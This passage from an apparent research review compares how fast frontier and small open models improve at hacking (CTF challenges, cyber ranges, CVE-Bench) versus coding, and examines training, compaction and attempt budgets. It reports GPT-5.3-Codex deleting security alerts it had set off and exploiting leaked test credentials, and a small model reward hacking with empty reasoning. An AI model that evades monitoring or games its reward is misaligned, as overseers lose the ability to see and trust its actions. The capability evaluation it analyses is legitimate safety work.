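The trend as a whole also cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training. Peters fitted it to seven models, of which only o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were reasoning models. He left o4-mini out of the fit and did not test o1, o3-mini or any version of GPT-4. The last non-reasoning model in the trend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out in October 2024, six months before o3. At a doubling time of five months, six months of progress would multiply the horizon by 2.3 even if reasoning training added nothing extra. Peters would have needed several models of each kind from the same months, with repeated runs and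 measured human times, to detect an extra jump. A larger study by Lyptus in 2026 grew out of his work.

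## August 2025 to February 2026: coding agents and a steep rise in CTF scores

OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 27% of the company's CTF challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% three months later. OpenAI published both figures that December in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) and said it expected later models to continue on the same trajectory. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and the models named after it are specialised for agentic programming. Both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are reasoning models, so the switch to reasoning can't explain the 49-percentage-point difference. OpenAI attributes it to the newer model's ability to keep working for much longer. An outside tester that compared the same two models found no improvement.

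### Forty-nine points on hacking, four on GitHub issues

The coding scores come from OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025). That post compares GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex, so the baselines in the table differ.

| Test | Earlier model | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Percentage-point gain | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CTF challenges | 27% (GPT-5) | 76% | 49 | 2.15 |
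| SWE-bench Verified | 73.7% (GPT-5.1-Codex) | 77.9% | 4.2 | 0.23 |
| SWE-Lancer, coding tasks | 66.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex) | 79.9% | 13.6 | 0.70 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.8% (GPT-5.1-Codex) | 58.1% | 5.3 | 0.21 |

In log-odds, the CTF gain is about nine times the gain on SWE-bench Verified. The mismatched baselines can't explain that difference. The two gains would be equal only if GPT-5 had scored about 29% on SWE-bench Verified, and o3 had already reached 69.1% in April. Even if GPT-5 was no better than o3, the coding gain would be only 0.46 in log-odds.

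The number of attempts matters more, because the CTF scores again allow 12 attempts per task and the SWE-bench scores allow only one. If every CTF task were equally hard, the two CTF scores would imply success rates of about 2.6% and 11.2% per attempt, a gain of 1.56 in log-odds. This correction is crude, but the gain in hacking is still well above the gain in coding.

Part of the small coding gain came from more thinking time, because OpenAI ran the older model at its "high" reasoning setting and the newer one at a new "extra high" setting. The software developer Simon Willison noted that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76.5% at "high", so comparing both models at that setting cuts the 4.2-point gain by a third.

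METR provides a matched comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI reports that METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5 and 2 hours 42 minutes for the newer model, with wide uncertainty around both. METR called this improvement on-trend. A horizon 1.2 times as long raises the log-odds of success on each task by about 0.16, assuming the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Performance on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software and research work, did not show the steep rise seen in OpenAI's CTF scores over those three months.

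### How compaction extends a run

A model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In an agent run, every command and its output go into the window, and when it fills up, the run stops or the scaffold has to discard some of the text. The 2024 *Cybench* scaffold kept only the last three responses.

Compaction is a less wasteful way to make room. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), this was the company's first model natively trained to work across several context windows. It works like this:

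1. The model works on the task until its session approaches the limit of the window.
2. It prunes the history and keeps the most important parts.
3. It continues in a fresh window that starts with the shortened history.
4. It repeats the process until it finishes the task.

OpenAI says it has seen the model work on one task for more than 24 hours this way.

Compaction is likely to help hacking more than bug fixing. An attacker who doesn't know where the weakness is has to try many paths, and each one can produce long logs. Once a path has failed, most of that output can be replaced by a line recording the failure. OpenAI wrote that most cyber challenges are limited in this way, and it allowed the model up to 10 context windows in its cyber tests.

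As an invented example, if each path has a 3% chance of leading to the flag, a model with room for 10 paths in one window succeeds about 26% of the time. With room for 50 paths, it succeeds about 78% of the time, without getting any better at judging or exploiting a path. Making 12 separate attempts already provides some of the same benefit, but each attempt starts with no record of what the others ruled out, so it may well repeat the same dead ends.

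A GitHub issue usually describes the problem, and the fix tends to be short. Many of these tasks probably fit in one window, so extra windows don't help.

### Evidence for and against longer runs

Even in August, the length of a run seemed to matter. OpenAI found that the smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini did better than the full GPT-5-thinking in its cyber range, the simulated networks it had introduced with o3. Without hints, the full model solved none of the five scenarios, while the smaller one solved one scenario in 2 of 30 attempts. With hints, the smaller model did much better than the full model. OpenAI thought this was probably because the full model typically ran for a shorter time.

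A second clue comes from CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit real weaknesses in web applications. OpenAI runs 34 of its 40 tasks, without showing the model the source code or describing the flaw. GPT-5.2-thinking, released in December 2025, could not extend its work across context windows the way GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could. OpenAI reported that it scored 11 points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though 8 points above GPT-5.1-thinking. Eleven points is about four tasks, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

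The outside test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can be read in two ways. Irregular, the security company that ran it (formerly Pattern Labs), had access to a compaction scaffold but not enough time to experiment with it much. OpenAI reports the following results from Irregular for the two models.

| Difficulty | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
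| Hard | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

GPT-5 solved 29 of the 41 challenges and the newer model solved 26, a change of −0.33 in log-odds with a standard error of about 0.5. This is compatible with no change or a modest gain, but not with a gain near 2.15. If compaction caused the rise in OpenAI's tests, we would expect a flat result when it is not fully used. The more sceptical reading is that the rise was specific to OpenAI's tasks and setup.

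Two other testers examined compaction more directly and found little benefit. METR's compaction scaffold did not perform significantly better than its usual one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, used compaction to rerun the tasks on which an attempt had exceeded 100,000 tokens. Scores improved slightly overall but got worse in some settings. Neither tested hacking, so compaction could still help a great deal on tasks that involve searching through many dead ends. OpenAI could check this by running the same model on the same CTF tasks with compaction switched off, but it did not report doing so.

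Compaction also combines a trained skill, deciding what to keep, with a larger token budget, since 10 context windows hold up to 10 times as much text as one. This comparison can't separate the two effects. A model without the skill might get part of the benefit from a scaffold that wrote summaries for it.

### Coding practice, test changes and a low baseline

Reinforcement learning on long coding tasks is another possible cause of the rise. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on real software work such as preparing and reviewing code changes, and trained the underlying reasoning model on agentic tasks in fields from mathematics to medicine. OpenAI doesn't mention hacking in either case, but it only gives examples of the training tasks. Even if hacking wasn't included, practice with terminals, logs and failed commands should help with CTF challenges.

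The cyber range results offer some support. OpenAI lists four scenarios that it ran on GPT-5 and its successors. GPT-5 failed all four, and GPT-5.1, also a general model, passed one. GPT-5-Codex, the coding version of GPT-5, passed two without having been trained in compaction, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four. One of the four was the online retailer, which no model could attack in April without part of the solution code. But a pass means at least one success in 16 attempts, so the difference between failing and passing may be a single lucky run.

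In April, o3 solved 59% of the professional CTF challenges. OpenAI gives GPT-5's score in August as 27%, although the two models performed about equally on its CTF tests. The score was lower because OpenAI had rebuilt the set in between with more recent challenges and removed the trivial ones. If GPT-5 and o3 really were about equal on professional tasks, the new set lowered scores by something like 1.4 in log-odds. Comparing o3's 59% directly with November's 76% would therefore badly underestimate the gain.

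The rise from 27% to 76% came after that change. For November, OpenAI lists new cyber-range scenarios and the addition of CVE-Bench, but no new CTF set. It ran both models 16 times per task and reported pass@12 for each. From November on, OpenAI reported only professional challenges, but in its December post it does not specify which difficulty tier the 27% refers to.

The baseline itself may have been too low. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, put GPT-5 into its own system within days of the launch. The system supplies hacking tools designed for language models, specialised agents and a coordinator that assigns the work. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported that the pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmarks rose from 55% with a mixture of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models to 79% with GPT-5, a gain of 1.12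 in log-odds from changing the model alone.

XBOW has a commercial interest in this result, and its benchmark is private. Still, OpenAI had found GPT-5 no better than o3, and de Moor and Ziegler had had little success with o3. If GPT-5 could do much more with better support, some of the 49 points reflect how well OpenAI's setup suited each model. Palisade's experiments with GPT-4o in 2024 had already shown how much a plain scaffold can understate a model's ability.

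De Moor and Ziegler also report that early reasoning models made XBOW's agent worse. DeepSeek-R1 once reasoned for many minutes before sending a single request to the target website, concluded that the site had a particular flaw, and wrote an elaborate attack script in which every address was wrong. Looking for a vulnerability requires exploration, and reasoning can't replace information the model hasn't collected. GPT-5, by contrast, wrote long sequences of commands that gathered information and then attempted a next step that depended on the result. De Moor and Ziegler suspect that OpenAI had paid more attention to this skill in training.

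### GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released two more coding models within three months, and scores on its different hacking tests no longer followed the same trend. The results come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). ITPro and Ubergizmo (2026) reported the coding scores. SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench that covers several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench tests command-line work.

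| Test | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional CTF | rose to OpenAI's best result so far | no material change |
| CVE-Bench | small rise | 87% to 90% |
| Cyber range | 9 to 8 of 11 scenarios | 8 to 12 of 15 scenarios |
| SWE-bench Pro | 50.8% (GPT-5.1) to 56.4% | 56.4% to 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 58.1% to 64.0% | 64.0% to 77.3% |

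GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the CTFs, CVE-Bench and both coding tests, but lower on the cyber range. It had compaction too, so compaction wasn't enough to prevent the drop. It failed two scenarios that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed, including one that required eavesdropping on network traffic to find a cryptographic flaw.

With GPT-5.3-Codex, the CTF and SWE-bench Pro scores barely changed. The large gains were on Terminal-Bench (0.65 in log-odds) and in the cyber range (1.25, with a standard error of about 0.8). Both involve operating a computer through many commands, and that skill may be what improved. The rise on CVE-Bench was about one task.

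In one of the new range scenarios, the model has to notice that a server on the network is running a modified program, find a copy of that program, work out how it functions and then exploit the server. In a CTF task, the instructions would have told the model to analyse the program. Earlier models solved the scenario only when OpenAI supplied the exact memory addresses they needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex solved it without that help.

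Models passed some scenarios in ways that relied less on the intended skill. In the eavesdropping scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex first found a password in system logs that OpenAI's test infrastructure was leaking. In another, it used a key from a log to get into the alert system and delete the alerts it had set off. After OpenAI closed both gaps, the model solved the eavesdropping scenario as intended but failed the other. OpenAI also closed an unintended route that GPT-5.2-Codex had used to pass a different scenario, and GPT-5.3-Codex then failed that scenario.

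The range scores also depend heavily on which scenarios OpenAI includes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 81.8% in the December card but 60% in the February card, because OpenAI had added four scenarios and the model failed all of them. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 80% on the February set, 20 points higher than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but comparing the headline figures across the two cards would show no progress.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability under its safety rules. OpenAI presented this as a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

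### Irregular: strong skills, no completed operation

Irregular used its own challenges to test each of these models. Most of them test a single kind of skill: attacking a network, finding and exploiting a vulnerability, or evading detection. The scores are average success rates.

| Model | Network attack | Vulnerability research | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August | 49% | 35% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November | 37% | 41% | 43% |
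| GPT-5.2-thinking, December | 100% | 83% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December | 79% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, February rerun | 100% | 80% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, February rerun | 68% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | 86% | 72% | 53% |

It is unclear how much of the large jump in scores between November and December came from the models, because Irregular had changed the test conditions. It allowed GPT-5 only 50 turns per challenge but gave GPT-5.2-thinking 1,000. A 50-turn limit prevents a model from benefiting from an ability to keep searching for 500 turns. The set of challenges also changed over time, and in December GPT-5.2-Codex was tested only on the medium and hard ones.

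These figures are unstable across reruns. GPT-5.2-thinking scored 73% on evasion in December and 53% in February, and that 20-point difference is larger than the gap between any two of the three models on evasion in February.

The February results show little sign of progress between models. GPT-5.3-Codex clearly beat GPT-5.2-Codex on network attacks, but GPT-5.2-thinking, which has no special coding training, had a perfect score there. Irregular also used different scaffolds, running GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex software with web search and the other two models in its own agent. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex calls the three models "materially similar", though OpenAI called its own cyber-range result for GPT-5.3-Codex "a clear step up".

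Irregular's second test, CyScenarioBench, requires a model to combine skills in a multi-stage operation. The model must choose between possible next steps on partial evidence, track what it has done and recover when something fails. Neither GPT-5.2-Codex nor GPT-5.3-Codex completed any of the scenarios.

Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex reports that, in one isolated challenge, the model diagnosed a cryptographic flaw in a custom protocol and wrote code that recovered the protected text. In the longer scenarios, its difficulty was in ordering techniques and adapting when they failed, rather than in carrying them out. GPT-5.3-Codex often identified a plausible way in but failed to follow it through, or held on to an early assumption that had proved wrong. Irregular had seen similar behavior in GPT-5, which sometimes found the right path but didn't take it.

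Some of the gap between isolated skills and whole operations is expected, because small failure rates compound over many steps. But OpenAI's cyber range also involves several steps, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, and it acknowledges that the range's networks contain fewer distractions than real ones and mostly lack defenders who might interrupt an attack. Irregular thought other scaffolds might be needed to find the upper limit of what GPT-5.2-Codex could do on CyScenarioBench.

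### A coding test near its ceiling

By the end of 2025, SWE-bench Verified barely distinguished the best models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 76.2% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 77.9%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, according to Willison, the same three models scored 42.8%, 54.2% and 58.1%, a spread of about 15 points compared with less than 2 on SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench measures somewhat different skills, but models that differed so much at the command line seem unlikely to have been almost equally good at repairing software.

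OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 that helps explain the bunching, and it stopped using the benchmark. The audit covered 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found evidence that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Because flawed tests lower scores and earlier exposure to the problems raises them, a change of a point or two near the top may not reflect a change in skill.

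The flawed tests make coding gains look smaller than they are. Fifty-nine percent of the 138 problems is about 82, or 16.4% of the whole set. If no model could pass those 82 legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. As a share of the remaining problems, the score would rise from 88.2% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 93.2% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That would be a gain of 0.61 in log-odds, compared with 0.23 for the raw scores.

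This ceiling is approximate, because a model can pass a flawed test by happening to write what the test expects or by remembering the published fix. Still, allowing for the ceiling reduces hacking's lead from ninefold to about three and a half times, so an analyst who ignored it could exaggerate the lead without making an arithmetical error.

CTF scores also rose more than scores on coding tests with more room for improvement. SWE-Lancer started at 66.3% and gained 0.70, roughly a third of the CTF gain. Terminal-Bench started near 50%, too low for a ceiling to have limited its gain, and rose by only 0.21. The CTF scores therefore did outpace the coding scores in November 2025, but by a smaller margin than SWE-bench Verified suggests.

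The choice of coding test mattered just as much afterwards. From GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex, the SWE-bench Pro score rose by 0.4 points and the Terminal-Bench score by 13.3. Both started between 56% and 64%, so saturation can't explain the small gain on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's professional CTF score did not change, so over those seven weeks hacking improved more slowly than coding as measured by Terminal-Bench, and at about the same rate as coding measured by SWE-bench Pro.

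## Experiments that vary reinforcement learning or thinking time alone

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI changed the training, the handling of long contexts and the length of a run together. Researchers working with smaller open models can change one of these and hold the rest fixed. Their experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mainly improves performance on the kinds of task a model practises. They also show that extra attempts can raise the CTF score of a model without reasoning training by about as much as the switch from GPT-4o to o1-preview did. Most of the models have between 8 and 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the largest commercial models.

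### One model before and after reinforcement learning

Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning is a small security model from Foundation AI, a research group at Cisco. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe its training in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that the group had trained further on 8 billion tokens of security text. They then tuned it on about two million examples with written-out reasoning, of which more than a quarter concerned security and about a third were mathematics or coding.

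The last step was reinforcement learning using DeepSeek's method, with five attempts at each question. The questions covered security, mathematics and following instructions, but not coding.

The researchers tested the model just before and just after this last stage.

| Test | What the model does | Before | After | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-RCM | matches a known vulnerability to its type of weakness | 69.5% | 75.3% | 0.29 |
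| CWE-Prediction | does the same for more recent vulnerabilities | 64.4% | 70.4% | 0.27 |
| CTIBench-ATE | extracts attack techniques from a description | 39.4% | 49.1% | 0.39 |
| CTI-Reasoning | answers multi-step questions about threats | 44.0% | 41.1% | −0.12 |
| MMLU-Security | answers general security questions | 80.6% | 78.2% | −0.15 |
| HumanEval | writes short programs | 82.3% | 79.9% | −0.16 |

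After reinforcement learning, the model's security scores rose and its coding score fell slightly. It had practised security questions but not coding during this stage, so a gap in this direction was likely however much the two skills have in common. Mathematics, which it also practised, rose by 10 points on the MATH benchmark. The fall on HumanEval, the coding benchmark, may not be real, since each score has a margin of about 3 points. The largest security gain, on CTIBench-ATE, is also uncertain. That benchmark has only 60 items, and its score combines missed and wrongly listed techniques, so the log-odds figure is only a rough guide.

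Some of the improvement may come from following instructions better. Scores on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several documents, rose from 9.6% to 54.8%, though the model had not trained on such questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the low starting score mainly to poor instruction-following. Better instruction-following probably explains less of the security gains, because scores on the multiple-choice security tests hardly changed even though those tests required answers in the same place.

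In all of the Foundation-Sec security tests, the model reads a description and gives an answer. It doesn't attack anything, so it never has to probe a server or recover from a failed command. Shanghai AI Lab had found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models scored almost the same on some tests of security knowledge, but R1 captured many more flags. The Foundation-Sec results could therefore leave out much of reinforcement learning's effect on exploitation.

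A failed version of the training also suggests that these tests need little reasoning. The model learned to give correct answers with empty or meaningless reasoning, sometimes just the word "No". The checker looked only at the final answer, and the training method favoured short outputs. The researchers had to add a penalty to restore the reasoning. They don't give scores for the failed version, but a model would presumably do much worse on a long CTF task if it skipped its reasoning.

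### Training on capture-the-flag tasks

Experiments that train directly on CTF tasks come closer to exploitation. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, wrote software that generates puzzles from 50 types of flawed or simple encryption. They generated 5,000 puzzles for training and another 50, which they checked by hand, for testing. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, which had no reasoning training, to solve the easy puzzles using up to four rounds of Python.

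The researchers gave 1 point for a correct flag, 0.5 for code that ran without an error, 0.2 for a well-formed tool request and 0.1 for a properly formatted answer, so an attempt could earn up to 0.8 without finding the flag. This partial credit did not make up for the rarity of correct flags on harder puzzles, where the model collected the smaller rewards and stopped working towards the flag. The researchers therefore used only easy puzzles.

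During training, the share of attempts that found the flag rose from about 10% to 30%. The trained model solved about 90% of the test puzzles at least once in eight attempts, but only 14% to 24% of them at least five times.

The size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives two baselines. The text gives the untrained model's success rate within eight attempts as 35%, but the tables imply 10%. The version trained without hints reaches 88%, a gain of 2.6 in log-odds from the higher baseline or 4.2 from the lower one. The 35% baseline seems more plausible, because a model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts can also score 10% within eight attempts only if it solves the same puzzles every time and never any others.

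The gains were much smaller on picoCTF, a set of 120 school-level challenges covering web security, forensics and other topics. Two versions of the trained model reached 18% in eight attempts, up from 7% or 10% depending on which baseline is right. The third version, trained without hints, gained only about one percentage point, although it was the most consistent on the original puzzles. The agent could not properly handle the files that came with 95 of the 120 challenges, which limited how much any training could help. Muzsai and colleagues did not test coding.

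Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026), in *unix-ctf*, tried another way to address the problem of rare success. Their software hides flags in a Linux system using 155 techniques, such as storing one in a file's little-known extra attributes. They put eight flags in each system, gave the model points for each one it found, and subtracted a small penalty for each turn.

A rough calculation shows why this helps. The untrained model, Qwen3-8B, found 11.6% of the flags in the final test. With one flag per system and eight attempts at it, all eight would fail about 37% of the time, and that group of attempts would provide no training signal for finding flags. With eight flags per system, at least one attempt would almost always find a flag, assuming the chances are independent.

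The researchers trained two versions for 40 rounds of 64 attempts. One started from the ordinary Qwen3-8B model. The other had first imitated 492 successful transcripts from a Claude model to learn the expected format.

| Test | Untrained | Trained directly | Trained after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hiding techniques kept out of training | 11.6% | 27.6% | 43.6% |
| InterCode-CTF, 100 tasks | 23% | 32% | 23% |
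| InterCode-Bash, 60 shell tasks | 80% | 87% | 70% |

Both versions improved on tasks with unfamiliar hiding techniques, by 1.07 and 1.77 in log-odds. On InterCode-CTF, the beginners' set that Palisade had used, the directly trained version gained 0.45, with a standard error of about 0.3. The other version gained nothing overall, although it had learned the training tasks better.

InterCode-Bash is the closest to a coding test in these experiments, because it asks for ordinary file operations with no hidden flag. The directly trained version gained 0.49, about the same as on InterCode-CTF, while the other trained version lost 0.54. These results give no evidence that practice on CTF tasks helps hacking more than it helps general command-line work. But 60 tasks are too few to show a modest difference, and the pass mark was lenient; all three versions scored zero under a stricter one. Bradway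 and colleagues also trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the difference between them.

These experiments show that a small model can learn CTF tasks quickly from automatic rewards. Much of what it learns is how to run code properly, submit answers in the right form and search a system. The best commercial models had largely mastered these skills by 2026, so gains of this size would be surprising in a frontier model.

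### Whether coding practice helps with hacking

Developers train models heavily on software repair, and this practice at coding might also raise the models' hacking scores. The content of the tests gives some reason to expect this. Bradway and colleagues had a small OpenAI model sort the tasks in several terminal and CTF benchmarks, including *Cybench*. The share that depended on special features of Unix rarely exceeded 30%, and most of the rest required ordinary programming or short combinations of standard commands. This is one model's judgement, and the researchers were arguing for a training set to fill the gap in Unix-specific tasks, but the overlap with coding is considerable.

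The most direct test of this idea produced evidence against it. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two models from the same family on 323 tasks from three CTF benchmarks. One was SWE-agent-LM, which other researchers had trained to fix GitHub issues, and the other was Qwen2.5-Instruct, a general model. They then trained both on CTF transcripts and tested them again.

The researchers made the transcripts without running any real challenge. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 acted as the contestant. Another simulated the terminal, using a published writeup to generate each command's output, and could also give hints. They kept 9,464 transcripts that reached the correct flag and left out competitions that appeared in their tests.

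| Model | Before CTF training | After CTF training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| SWE-agent-LM, 7B | 0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32B | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM, 32B | 12.7% | 26.3% |

Zhuo and colleagues concluded that debugging skill does not transfer to cybersecurity, but the last column suggests a narrower conclusion. After the same CTF training, the software models scored almost the same as the general ones, with a difference of a tenth of a point at 7 billion parameters. If software training had destroyed the underlying skill, two passes through a set of transcripts would probably not have restored it so completely. They also found that the 7B model was failing to follow basic instructions, probably because it had overfitted to one scaffold and one type of task. Even once that problem was gone, software training gave neither model an advantage.

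The comparison is flawed because SWE-agent-LM was built on Qwen2.5-Coder, the programming version of the family, not the general version in the table. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32B Coder model had a 58% success rate per attempt on 36 InterCode-CTF tasks. SWE-agent-LM solved 34% of a larger selection from the same benchmark. The scaffolds differ, but the gap makes it more likely that software training lowered the score.

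Commercial reasoning models may not share this weakness. SWE-agent-LM learned by imitating transcripts, whereas developers train commercial models with reinforcement learning in many kinds of environment, which should make them less dependent on one format. OpenAI reported the opposite pattern to *Cyber-Zero*, with GPT-5-Codex passing two cyber-range scenarios that the general GPT-5 had failed.

Training on CTF tasks helps more reliably. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), the same team built 658 working challenges and trained models on just 486 successful transcripts from them. Scores on the three CTF benchmarks rose by up to 9.9 percentage points. In *Cyber-Zero*, the 32B version of Qwen3 gained 11.4 points. Both studies trained models by imitation, so they show that suitable examples help but don't measure what reinforcement learning would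 add.

The phone maker Xiaomi has published the closest thing to a large-scale version of these experiments. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two models, the larger with about a trillion parameters, trained on coding, general office work, visual tasks and cybersecurity in a single reinforcement learning run. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one.

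During reinforcement learning on a fixed starting model, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, rose from 58.4% to 72.6%, and the smaller model's rose from 48.7% to 65.7%. These are gains of 0.64 and 0.70 in log-odds. Xiaomi reports that scores on its own cybersecurity benchmark also rose steadily. Reinforcement learning at this scale can evidently improve both skills together. But because the models practised both, we can't tell from these results whether coding practice improved hacking or hacking practice improved coding.

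### More attempts without more training

Wei and colleagues left the model's training alone in most of their tests and asked how much a would-be attacker could gain by spending more computing power on it. Their model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, had no training in long reasoning. They tried three ways of using more computation while the model worked on a task:

- running the task again from the start, up to 10 times;
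- allowing more rounds of commands in each attempt, from 10 up to 30; and
- having the model read its failed attempt and rewrite the instructions for the next one.

The starting score was 58% for a single attempt of 20 rounds. With a budget of eight hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, costing less than $36, the best method raised the score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. This is a gain of at least 1.1 in log-odds. Palisade earlier found a gain of 1.13 on nearly the same set of tasks when it replaced GPT-4o with o1-preview.

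The comparison favors extra attempts because o1-preview got its score in one try. It still shows that extra attempts can produce a reported gain of this size without reasoning training.

Rewriting the instructions worked better than trying again, even though it took only one extra response from the model per attempt. The model looks at what went wrong and sets out a different plan, which is a crude form of the backtracking that reasoning models learn. Allowing more rounds helped less as the limit rose, partly because the model got stuck repeating the same command. METR had seen GPT-4 fail in the same way, but o1 mostly avoided it. A larger budget may therefore help a reasoning model more than an ordinary one, which would make it hard to add up the separate contributions of budget and reasoning training.

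Extra attempts are more useful in hacking than in software repair. A captured flag proves success, so an agent can keep trying until it has one, whereas the tests that grade software repairs are hidden from it. Wei and colleagues note that real attacks can be an exception, because a live system may lock an account or block an address after a few failures. Against such systems, only the single-attempt score is a fair guide.

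Repeated attempts gave limited gains on harder tasks. In *Cyber-Zero*, a second attempt at the university-level tasks of NYU CTF Bench raised the ordinary Qwen3-14B's score from 2.0% to 3.0%. The version trained on CTF transcripts scored 7.7% in one attempt and stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested, up to five.

Token limits also matter, as they did for o1-preview on *Cybench*. Muzsai and colleagues compared OpenAI's o3 with GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model from the same month, on their 50 encryption puzzles. Without tools and with a limit of 4,096 tokens, o3 solved 32% in eight attempts and GPT-4.1 solved 26%. With Python and a limit of 8,192 tokens, o3 solved 92% and GPT-4.1 solved 34%. The researchers say the lower limit cut o3's reasoning short. Python must also account for some of the difference, and because they changed both conditions together, the effect of thinking time alone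 is unknown.

### The experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would make two versions of one base model, with and without reasoning training, and run both on hacking and coding tasks. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are close to such a pair, but V3 had probably already received some reasoning training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking switch changes only how long the model thinks, so it doesn't test the effect of training.

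Both versions should have the same pre-training and instruction tuning. The control version should also see the training questions with worked answers, so that it has met the same material. The choice of questions then determines what the experiment can show:

- Training only on mathematics and science would test whether general reasoning skill carries over to hacking and coding.
- Adding GitHub issues would show whether software practice helps with CTF tasks.
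- Adding CTF tasks in a separate run would show whether the benefit also works in the other direction.

The tests would use one command-line scaffold, new tasks and equal token budgets for hacking and coding. Testers would repeat them at several budgets, since small budgets would measure each version's efficiency and large ones its best performance. Wei and colleagues recommend raising such limits until scores stop improving.

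The result would be one number, the log-odds gain on hacking minus the log-odds gain on coding:

D = [L(h₁) − L(h₀)] − [L(c₁) − L(c₀)],

where L is the log-odds of a score, h₀ and h₁ are the hacking scores without and with reasoning training, and c₀ and c₁ are the coding scores. If D is clearly above zero, reasoning training helps hacking more.

The test would need far more tasks than *Cybench* contains. If all four scores are near 30% and the model makes one attempt per task, then with 40 tasks of each kind, D has a standard error of about 0.7, so only a difference of roughly 1.4 or more could be distinguished from chance. Detecting a difference of 0.5 with 80% probability would take about 600 tasks of each kind. Running every version on the same tasks, several times each, would reduce that number. The training would also need to be repeated, because the two unix-ctf versions turned out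 so differently.

A university group could afford this experiment with a small model. Muzsai and colleagues trained theirs on a single processor, and Xiaomi has released a 9-billion-parameter model, training software and task environments. But a small model fails nearly all professional CTF tasks, so the experiment would have to use easier ones, and its results might not apply to harder attacks. Large developers are better placed to run it because they already run both kinds of test on their finished models and presumably have copies from before and after reasoning training.

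## Task-length trends for cyber and software since the first reasoning models

Without such an experiment on large models, the next best evidence is how fast time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, have grown from one model to the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that the best models' time horizons have doubled about every 4.7 months in hacking and every 4.2 months in software work since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. These rates are too close to tell apart. Records going back to 2019 show that both trends steepened around 2024. The software trend steepened more in most versions of the calculation, but choosing different dates and tasks can reverse that result.

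### From success rates to a doubling time

Testers work out a doubling time in two steps. They begin by reading each model's 50% horizon off a fitted success curve, as Kwa and colleagues did. As METR (2026) explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. For a success rate of 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. If β is 0.86, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

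The testers then take the models that were the best available when they came out and fit a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

log₂ h = a + b × (release date in months).

The slope b is the number of doublings per month, so the doubling time is 1/b months. With a doubling time of d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year.

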